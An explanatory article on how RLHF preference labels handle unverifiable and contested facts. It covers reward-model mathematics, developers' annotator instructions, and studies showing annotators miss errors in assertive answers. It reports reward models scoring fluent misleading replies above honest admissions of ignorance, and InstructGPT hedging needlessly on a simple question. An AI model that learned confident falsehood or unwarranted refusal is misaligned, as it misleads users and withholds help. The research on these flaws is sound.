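# Unverifiable and Contested Facts in Human Preference Labelling for Language Models

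## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A developer collects the judgements, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants.

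The annotators who judge the outputs constantly encounter factual claims. They cannot check some of these claims with the knowledge, time and tools they have. Other claims are disputed, and the news sources one annotator trusts contradict those another trusts. Annotators still have to choose an answer, and training normally treats that choice the same way as a choice about grammar or tone.

### From two answers to a label

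In an invented example, a user asks a language model how long the first transatlantic telegraph cable worked. The model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, is a probability distribution over possible answers, so sampling from it twice can give two different replies. Answer A, which is made up, is that the cable carried messages for nearly two years, until a storm off Ireland snapped it in 1860. Answer B, which is correct, is that it failed after about three weeks, in 1858. An annotator reads both and picks the one they judge better, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

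*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, producing about 13,000 prompt-answer pairs for a first round of ordinary fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were far more labelled pairs than prompts. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model, described below, scored the outputs.

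Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected labels inside live conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators typed a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation from the one they chose. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. The instructions told annotators to press a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, so much of their indecision presumably never reached the training data.

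Labels of this kind are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two people labelling each item. The two gave the same preference 59% of the time. That figure is low partly because "no preference" was an allowed answer, and agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" from either person counts as compatible with any answer. The same people also scored each reply separately on a five-point scale, and the preferences implied by their scores matched their stated preferences in only 60% of cases. A preference label therefore depends partly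 on how the question is asked, and Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality", which they deliberately left undefined.

None of these percentages measures accuracy. Two annotators who both believe the story about the storm agree perfectly.

### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model that predicts which answer annotators would prefer, by giving each answer a number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the version that opens the account in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward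 and can be any number, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, often written $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as $r_A-r_B$ grows.

Suppose that 64 of 100 annotators choose answer A, the false one. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which here means choosing the gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ that maximises

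$$64\ln\sigma(\Delta) + 36\ln(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

The maximum lies where $\sigma(\Delta)=0.64$. The gap $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, so the gap is about 0.58. A preference rate of 90% would give a gap of about 2.2, and an even split would give a gap of zero.

Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

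The 64-to-36 split in the example is a simplification, because Ouyang and colleagues saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The reward model has to estimate such a rate from many similar pairs, such as others that set a vivid, detailed answer beside a short one. Any pattern in annotators' choices on those pairs affects how the model scores the next vivid, detailed answer, whether it is about cables or anything else.

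Bai and colleagues used comparisons held back from training to test whether score gaps correctly predict how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. For a gap of 0.58, which they convert to about 100 points on the chess Elo scale, the predicted rate is 64%. The predictions matched people's choices very closely for a reward model fitted to helpfulness labels alone, and were slightly under-confident for one fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The scores became unreliable when training pushed answers towards much higher rewards than the labelled data contained. Within the tested range, the results are good evidence that a reward model can predict choices well. They are evidence only about choices, because the calculation does not use the actual history of the cable.

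### From the reward model to an updated policy

The developer now uses the reward model's scores to change the language model. A training algorithm draws answers from the policy, scores them, raises the probability of answers with high scores and lowers the probability of the rest, many times over. Left alone, this process would drive the policy towards whatever peculiar text happens to score highest, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

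$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. If the policy comes to give an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer contributes about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty average each time it appears.

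Ouyang and colleagues used this objective, and in their main models they added a term that kept the policy good at predicting ordinary text, because performance on several standard language tests had fallen without it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents a different way to learn from human preferences, but still defines RLHF by the Bradley–Terry formula and the penalised reward.

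*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution to the objective. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and that $\beta$ is 1. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the updated model gives A, the false answer, 64% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. If the starting model favoured the true answer and gave A only 10% of the time, training raises that to about 16%. The result therefore depends on both what the model learned before RLHF and the labels, which can reinforce or counteract that learning. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the labels' effect.

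Developers can repeat the cycle. Bai and colleagues gave their annotators newly trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks, so in each new round the annotators compared answers already shaped by earlier labels.

### What annotators were told about truth

Everything so far depends on what annotators think they should reward. Two documents from 2022 give unusual detail on this, though they are now historical and cover only two developers.

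Ouyang and colleagues asked OpenAI's annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling data for the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models for the published results. The researchers acknowledged the mismatch. They wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about", but that putting them first in training raised hard design questions, above all about when a model should refuse, which they left for later.

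The instructions printed in the paper are from the final evaluation, the stricter of the two regimes. They define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good output rejects the premise, and a reply that the reason is unclear counts as a failure. Even under these rules, annotators were to favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice.

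The printed excerpt contains no instruction to look claims up, and OpenAI did not test for this skill when recruiting. It chose contractors on how well they flagged sensitive speech, how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, how they answered delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. The project did have a general instruction to skip items that required expertise the annotator lacked. This keeps some uncheckable claims out of the data, but only when annotators notice that they lack the expertise, and the story of the storm off Ireland does not look like a matter for experts.

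Annotators also had instructions to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that no accurate prediction was possible.

InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3 on the paper's measures. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These tasks suit human labelling because the annotator can check the output against the source, whereas a question like the one about the cable comes with no source text.

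At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more "helpful and honest" reply. In longer instructions on a separate page, they listed invented facts, websites and statistics as the most common bad behaviour. They asked annotators to fact-check the model when it made a plausible claim about something specific, and to distrust every web link it gave, since it had no internet access.

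Bai and colleagues wrote that they "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly". Annotators often preferred replies containing links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. This is unsurprising given their working conditions. Among the regular annotators, those hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. They were paid per task, which the researchers acknowledged encouraged quick conversations. The team chose its regular annotators for their writing quality and did not filter them by label accuracy. Researchers usually score annotators against a sample they have labelled themselves, but the team found this hard to apply to open-ended conversation. Honesty was also not the project's main target, because the team thought other techniques might teach it more efficiently than human feedback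 alone.

Anthropic asked its annotators to verify specific claims but did not rely on them to do so. OpenAI asked its annotators to judge truthfulness, apparently without requiring them to verify anything outside the prompt.

### Where human labels stand in 2025 and 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. In AI feedback, a model picks the better answer in place of a human annotator. With a rubric, a person or, often, a model scores an answer against a written list of criteria. For some tasks a program can check the result, for instance by running a piece of code against tests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, used AI feedback to train for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. People probably still made most of the judgements of fact, since Anthropic had asked annotators about honesty when they labelled for helpfulness, not harmlessness.

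Anthropic still uses human preference labels. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published alongside the model, the company writes that workers on outside platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes "substantial post-training" towards the values in the company's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The description gives no breakdown between human and AI feedback.

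Outside scrutiny does not easily fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades developers on disclosure, includes a question about which methods a developer uses to acquire data (Stanford CRFM, *Anthropic Transparency Report*, December 2025). Human annotation and generation by models are separate categories, but a developer that runs ordinary RLHF on its own model's outputs falls under both. A developer can therefore truthfully report both methods with almost any mixture of the two.

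These documents show that one leading developer still used human preference labels to train recent models. They do not show how much of the reward comes from such labels, whether a person or an automated system judges the factual claims, or what annotators are now told about truth. Practice at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere may differ, and the 2022 instructions are a poor guide to current practice at any developer.

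### True, judged true, preferred

RLHF uses only an annotator's preference for an answer about the telegraph cable, not whether the answer is true or whether the annotator judges it true.

Three annotators might all choose the false answer A for different reasons. The first has never heard of the cable and finds the storm convincing. The second suspects that A is wrong but has instructions to put helpfulness first, like those for InstructGPT's training data, and A is the fuller reply. The third knows that B is right but finds it curt. Only the first is mistaken about the facts, and better evidence would have changed that annotator's label. Different instructions might have changed the second annotator's label. All three submit the same label, so the reward model's training data does not show why they chose A.

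Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of answers that people had written for the purpose. In one pair, the user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other reply is a fluent explanation with an official website as its claimed source, but it wrongly says that there are 270 electors in all and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win. The real figures are 538 and 270. The test counted the admission of ignorance as the better answer, but the reward models scored the explanation far higher. The reward models were correct on 86% of the test overall, and the researchers noted that they had trained them only on text from language models, which may explain such a large error on a human-written answer. But in all three of the confident errors the researchers singled out, the reward models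 scored a polished, misleading reply above an honest, unhelpful one.

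## What makes a fact unverifiable or contested

A claim is unverifiable if a given annotator cannot check it with the knowledge, time, tools and evidence available, so the same claim may be unverifiable for one annotator and easy for another to check. For example, a pharmacist can usually tell at a glance whether an answer gives a safe dose of a common drug, but most annotators cannot.

A factual claim is contested when sizeable groups, or the sources they trust, disagree about whether it is true. An annotator can judge such a claim without knowing about the dispute.

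### Verifiability as a relation

The relation $V(c,a,t,k,e)$ holds when annotator $a$, with $t$ minutes and tools $k$, could reach a well-founded verdict on claim $c$ from the evidence $e$ accessible at the time. Changing any one variable can make the relation fail. For example, almost any annotator with a web browser could refute the false story about the telegraph cable, but without the browser, only someone who already knew the history could.

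Whether a fact is verifiable depends on what annotators could check, even if they don't check it. For example, Anthropic's annotators could have checked the links in replies they preferred, but often did not, and some of those links were dead. Annotators who cannot check a claim may still hold a firm opinion about it, or may choose an answer without any real opinion.

Developers have much control over whether annotators can verify a fact, because they set the working conditions. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that outside firms employed annotators to judge answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. The annotators had no specific expertise in these subjects and as little as three minutes for some answers. In its guidelines, Google told them to look for misleading content using their "current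 knowledge or quick web search" and said that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. Google replied that some of these workers may have been judging tone or presentation, that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy.

Another of the Bard tasks was much easier to check. Annotators received sentences from an answer together with their sources. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes Google's warning that such answers often misrepresent the evidence or add to it. An annotator can catch both faults by reading the source, if it is short enough to read in the time allowed, but this check does not show whether the source itself is right.

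Rules about when annotators may skip an item affect how many uncheckable claims enter the data. Google once had a rule like OpenAI's that let annotators skip items outside their expertise. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that this rule no longer applied to annotators judging Gemini, Bard's successor. They were now told to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. Google said that this need not harm accuracy, since people can usefully judge formatting without knowing the subject, and repeated that the ratings did not directly affect its algorithms. Any developer that did train on such ratings would need to keep the notes attached, because otherwise a high rating for formatting would raise the reward for the whole answer, including a drug dose that the annotator never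 assessed.

### Seven cases

Claims resist checking, or attract dispute, for different reasons, and each reason calls for something different.

| Case | What stands in the annotator's way | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable but slow | The evidence is public, but finding or working through it takes longer than the time allowed | More time |
| Beyond the annotator's expertise | The annotator can find the evidence but cannot assess it | A specialist |
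| Private or missing evidence | Only a few people have the evidence, or nobody does | Disclosure, which may never come |
| Not yet settled | The evidence is still arriving, as in breaking news | Waiting |
| Settled among specialists, disputed by the public | The annotator's trusted sources may reject the specialists' answer | A reason to trust the specialists |
| Disputed among specialists | Qualified people draw different conclusions from the same evidence | New evidence or better methods |
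| Dependent on accepted authority | The answer changes with the government, court or other body whose ruling counts | Naming that body in the claim |

Claims are unverifiable when they are slow to check, when the expertise or evidence needed to check them is missing, or when the events they describe are unfinished. The last three cases make claims contested. A claim can fit several cases at once, and can move between them as evidence appears or a dispute starts.

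### Five claims put to the test

The Google guidelines that Alba describes include an example about finding the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. An annotator with no medical training can quickly find a usual starting dose and reject an answer that is far from it. But if the user mentions kidney disease and says they already take a diuretic, the usual dose may be too high, and the annotator has to know enough to suspect this before searching for it. A pharmacist might find the right dose within the same three minutes, so the main obstacle is expertise. The dose is not contested, because no sizeable group argues for a different one.

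Claims about a private person are harder to check. A user asks about a retired schoolteacher who has never appeared in the news, and the model replies that she taught chemistry for 31 years and once played chess for her county. Her family could check this, but an annotator could search all week and find nothing. Expertise doesn't help, and again there is no dispute, since hardly anyone has a view. The guidelines that Alba quotes include a biographical error that anyone can look up. An answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dates his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google acknowledged the error in the guidelines but called it minor in the context of the question, so an annotator who followed them might knowingly prefer an answer containing a false claim.

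The third claim names the group responsible for an attack that news outlets reported an hour ago. Investigators may not know yet, and a specialist in political violence can offer little more than an informed guess. The claim may already be contested if two governments have blamed different groups. Suppose an annotator prefers the answer that names group X, and a court convicts members of X two years later. The label turns out to match the facts, but the annotator had no good grounds for it at the time. If the answer instead claims that group X *has said* it carried out the attack, the annotator can immediately look for the statement. Verifiability therefore depends on the exact claim and can differ completely between claims on the same topic.

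The origin of COVID-19 is publicly disputed, and evidence about it is missing. In June 2025 a scientific advisory group reported to the World Health Organization (WHO) that the weight of available evidence suggested spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, must nevertheless remain open, and appealed to China to share what it knew. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that when, where and how the virus reached people cannot be known for certain without more data.

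NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided over the origin of COVID-19 than the US intelligence agencies, some of which favour an accidental leak with low to moderate confidence. In 2025 the Trump administration put up a web page called "LAB LEAK: The True Origins of COVID-19". According to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, the page contains no new scientific study and restates the main conclusions of a December 2024 report by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. An annotator who searches the web can therefore find official sources that contradict each other. In three minutes, most people could do little more than go with the source they already trust. A virologist could weigh the published studies properly, but still could not see the data that China has not shared.

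Even complete evidence might not settle who owns a disputed territory. Britain administers the Falkland Islands and Argentina claims them, and an annotator can check both facts in a minute. Whether the islands belong to Britain or Argentina depends on which principles of title one accepts and who has the standing to apply them. An international lawyer could explain the competing arguments much better than a layperson, but could not point to a ruling that both governments accept. An annotator can check a claim tied to a specific authority, such as that the islands are British territory under British law.

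The dose and the biography show that a claim can be unverifiable without being contested. Contested claims that are easy to verify are just as common. An annotator can look up the certified result of the 2020 US presidential election in moments, yet a sizeable group of Americans still rejects it. Better tools would do little for annotators in that group, because they can already find the official result but do not believe it.

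### Contested by whom

Some readers will object to putting the 2020 election, or even the origin of COVID-19, in a category called "contested". The definition is based on whether groups disagree, regardless of how good their reasons are. A well-funded campaign could therefore turn a settled fact into a contested one by persuading enough people, and calling it contested would then suggest that the question is open. Journalists use the term "false balance" for the similar mistake of giving two sides equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on several of the main studies of the outbreak, told NPR in 2022 that if the virus had come from a laboratory, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of the first cases clustering around the Wuhan market by coincidence. Someone who finds his analysis convincing may see no reason to call the virus's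 origin contested in 2026.

The word "contested" describes what people believe, and the strength of the evidence is a separate judgement. Both matter for preference labels. If 40% of annotators believe that an election was stolen, their belief can affect their labels whether or not any serious evidence supports it. A developer who marks the question as settled and looks no further will miss this effect. A more useful record would state who disputes the claim (specialists, governments or the public) and, separately, how strong the evidence is on each side.

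It also helps to apply "contested" to single claims rather than whole topics, because claims about a debated topic are not all equally open. According to Al Jazeera, a US intelligence assessment declassified in 2023 recorded that all the agencies rejected the claim that the virus that causes COVID-19 was developed as a biological weapon, and almost all thought it had not been genetically engineered. They disagreed about whether the outbreak began with a laboratory accident. Calling "the origin of COVID-19" contested without saying which claim is meant makes the bioweapon theory seem more credible than it is.

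This answers most of the objection, but two difficulties remain. First, someone has to decide who counts as a specialist, and here virologists and intelligence analysts have different expertise and partly different evidence. Second, "contested" is meant as a description, but in a developer's guidelines it may come to mean "do not take sides". The definition does not settle how a model should answer contested questions.

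If developers call a question contested only when specialists dispute it, they risk the opposite error of treating a leading hypothesis as established. The members of WHO's advisory group, who favour an animal origin for COVID-19, explicitly declined to call it certain.

### Other reasons for disagreement

Annotators also disagree for reasons that have little to do with facts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Among pairs where at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers analysed samples of these disagreements by hand and sorted the causes into ten categories.

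| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
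| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. The shares are approximate. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same new examples, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The last row, which covers invented facts, other mistakes and garbled text in the answers, is the closest to this subject. Zhang and colleagues say such errors divide annotators because they can be hard to detect or because annotators can differ over how much they matter. Only the first reason concerns verification, since two people who both know the correct date of *Moonwalker* may still disagree about how much a wrong date should count against an otherwise good answer. On this classification, unverifiable facts explain fewer than a quarter of the disagreements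 in either dataset, and perhaps far fewer. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want from an answer, with over 75% of cases involving factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request.

That conclusion is convincing for disagreement, but it gives no estimate of how often annotators get facts wrong, because the study excludes pairs where a shared false belief leads all the annotators to the same choice. The taxonomy also has no category for contested claims, so a disagreement over a disputed premise would have to go under another category, perhaps refusals. Some disagreements about length may also stem from uncertainty about facts. An annotator who cannot tell which of two medical answers is right may choose the longer one because it looks better researched, while another may distrust it for the same reason.

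Earlier work separated some of these causes. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of annotator disagreement on legal cases, summarises taxonomies that list annotator error and imprecise annotation schemes alongside personal opinion and ambiguous text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes under data, task and annotator, and considers whether each produces systematic or random variation. The distinction matters because random errors cancel out over many labels, but collecting more labels does not remove shared errors, which many annotators make in the same direction.

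One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would change an annotator's label. Two people with different tastes in poetry can know everything about both poems and still choose differently. If the instructions are vague, as when Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their students to judge an undefined "quality", a clearer question may bring the labels together. A careless annotator will often correct a mistake on a slower second reading. An annotator facing an unverifiable claim may read slowly, follow clear instructions and still get it wrong, because they lack the necessary evidence or training. With a contested claim, they may already have the evidence but distrust whoever produced it.

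### What annotators are there to do

A conflict between a label and the facts does not by itself show what went wrong, because annotators can have different roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with, because the aim is to reproduce their view. Coyne places InstructGPT in this role because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and because they screened annotators partly for agreement with the researchers.

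Annotators in the evidence role give designers independent reasons for beliefs about the world or about what a community thinks. It is irrational for designers to ignore such evidence when it is good. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project as using annotators in this role, because Bai and colleagues mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

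Authority, by contrast, belongs to a random or representative group of annotators, which acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". The group's decisions give designers a reason to act because of who made them, even if the designers think the group chose badly. A lone annotator lacks this authority, and Coyne thinks designers probably also have to consent to the arrangement.

Suppose an annotator prefers an answer with a dangerous dose of lisinopril. In the extension role, the annotator has failed to do what the designers would have done, and the designers can correct the label. But if the designers hold the same false belief about the dose, the annotator has represented them faithfully and the designers are at fault. Coyne allows that designers may want annotators to track the truth rather than the designers' opinions. In that case, they should choose annotators for medical knowledge,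 much as they would in the evidence role.

In the evidence role, the dangerous label is misleading evidence, and the remedy is to find annotators who are better placed to know, or to give the existing ones more time and better tools. A majority vote helps only under certain conditions. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns voters who judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 independent annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance, perhaps because the false answer sounds more professional. When nobody in the pool can check the dose, the labels are evidence mainly about which answer looks more plausible, though they might still be excellent evidence about what the community believes.

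A representative group cannot make a dose safe by voting for it, and has no authority to try. It may, however, be able to decide how a model should behave. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is an objective fact about the winner, but argues that the choice to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy and calls for public input. On this view, a vote for refusal could be legitimate even though the facts are clear, but a vote for naming the wrong winner could not, at least if the group's authority covers only the model's conduct.

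Coyne advises choosing the role according to the standard behind the question. If the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes, as with a drug dose, he recommends the evidence role. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so annotators should supply evidence about that community. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he allows extension or authority and rules out evidence. Ownership of the Falklands seems to be such a question, but the date when Argentina first claimed them is not.

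The advice is sound for drug doses only if the annotators have relevant knowledge. Coyne reasons that model designers know no more about doses than annotators do. That is probably true of most software engineers, but most annotators also know no more than the engineers. The Bard annotators, who had three minutes and a quick search, were badly placed to give expert judgments on lisinopril.

A single preference label can mix all three roles. Coyne criticises the InstructGPT instruction to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless" because it does not specify whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. Given two answers about the origin of COVID-19, one annotator might choose the answer they think the developer wants, another the answer they believe, and a third the answer they think a public chatbot should give.

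## How annotators judge claims they have not checked

An annotator who reads that a storm snapped the transatlantic telegraph cable in 1860 would need several minutes to check the claim, but can see at once how confident, fluent and long the answer is and whether it cites sources. When checking takes a lot of time or effort, annotators tend to judge by these features instead of the facts.

Judging an unchecked claim by how well it is written is often a reasonable shortcut. People who know a subject tend to write about it clearly and in detail, so a polished answer from a person is probably more likely to be right than a clumsy one. The shortcut is much less reliable for language models, which can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

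Pay gives annotators another reason not to check claims. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid annotators £0.60 to look for errors in each pair of answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The median annotator earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, and few annotators could have checked much in that time. An annotator who spent ten minutes on each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists limited resources, knowledge gaps and cognitive biases as reasons why annotators' feedback is unreliable.

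### Which errors lower a score

Hosking and colleagues recruited two groups of annotators to find out which faults lower an answer's overall score. One group marked whether each of ten kinds of error was present in each answer. The other rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they were the user. Nobody could join both groups, so the list of errors could not influence the second group's scores.

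The ten errors were harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, exceeding a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. The 900 answers came from four language models and a set of human-written references. The three tasks were summarising a news article, describing a product from its specifications, and explaining how to do something.

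The researchers then predicted the second group's scores from the first group's marks:

$$\hat{q} = b - \sum_{k} w_k e_k$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the predicted score, $b$ is the predicted score of an answer with no marked errors, and $e_k$ is 1 if annotators marked error $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is the number of points deducted for error $k$. The researchers fitted the weights with Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets a weight to exactly zero if it contributes little.

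Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered scores, but by much less. The four types with no weight were the rarest, each in under 1% of answers, so the result is not evidence that annotators tolerate harmful or ungrammatical text. Prolific, the platform that supplied the annotators, suggests in its account of the study that refusals weighed so heavily because people find it annoying when a model refuses a harmless question.

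A refusal is also obvious at a glance. Annotators' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A low weight for factual errors could mean that the people giving scores did not notice them, or that they noticed and did not mind. The weight may also be low partly because annotators missed some errors when marking them. The regression treats an answer with an overlooked error as correct, which tends to make the estimated effect of factual errors on scores too small. Annotators rarely overlook refusals. The weights are therefore better evidence that annotators punish visible faults than of how much they care about truth.

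Annotators' judgements also depend on what they have just been asked to look for. The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every kind of error, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. Annotators also preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem.

### An answer to the wrong question

To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators rated this mismatched answer below the matching one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers they judged.

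In this check, annotators unexpectedly marked answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often when they answered the wrong question. A true statement is still true in that case, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Marks for repetition, refusal and format did not get worse in the same way. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early impression of the whole answer, which then influences their judgement of each fault.

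Some of the extra marks may come from an understandable reading of the answer. If the request gives the specifications of a kettle and the answer describes a tent, an annotator might take the answer as a false description of the kettle. This does not explain the extra marks for self-contradiction, which depends only on the answer.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues then varied how the answers sounded. They told the models to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. In another pair of instructions, they told the models to use either short, simple words or technical language. Annotators saw the requests and answers but not these instructions. As before, one group scored quality and another marked errors, this time on 1,500 answers. A third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was, and their ratings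 confirmed that the instructions had worked.

Telling a model to sound unsure may change how often it is wrong, so the authors also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The table shows how often annotators and authors found factual errors and inconsistencies (misstatements of something in the request). It excludes refusals because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

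| Style requested | Factual errors: annotators | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: annotators | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Among answers written without instructions about style, the researchers found factual errors in about one in five, while annotators found them in about one in 23. Annotators marked errors in cautious answers more than three times as often as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones.

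Preference labels only rank answers, so this reversal matters more than how many errors annotators missed overall. If they had missed four fifths of the errors in every style, the more accurate style would still look better on average. Here, ranking the two styles by the annotators' marks would put the less accurate one first.

The results for inconsistency are surprising because checking should have been easy. The summarising request included the whole article, so annotators could compare the answer with it without searching for anything, though they had to read it closely. They still found only about a third as many inconsistencies as the authors did.

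Complex language did not have the same effect. Annotators marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, though the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Both assertive and complex language seemed to distract annotators from repetition, which they could have spotted without outside knowledge. They marked it in 3.2% of complex answers, while the authors marked it in 15.2%.

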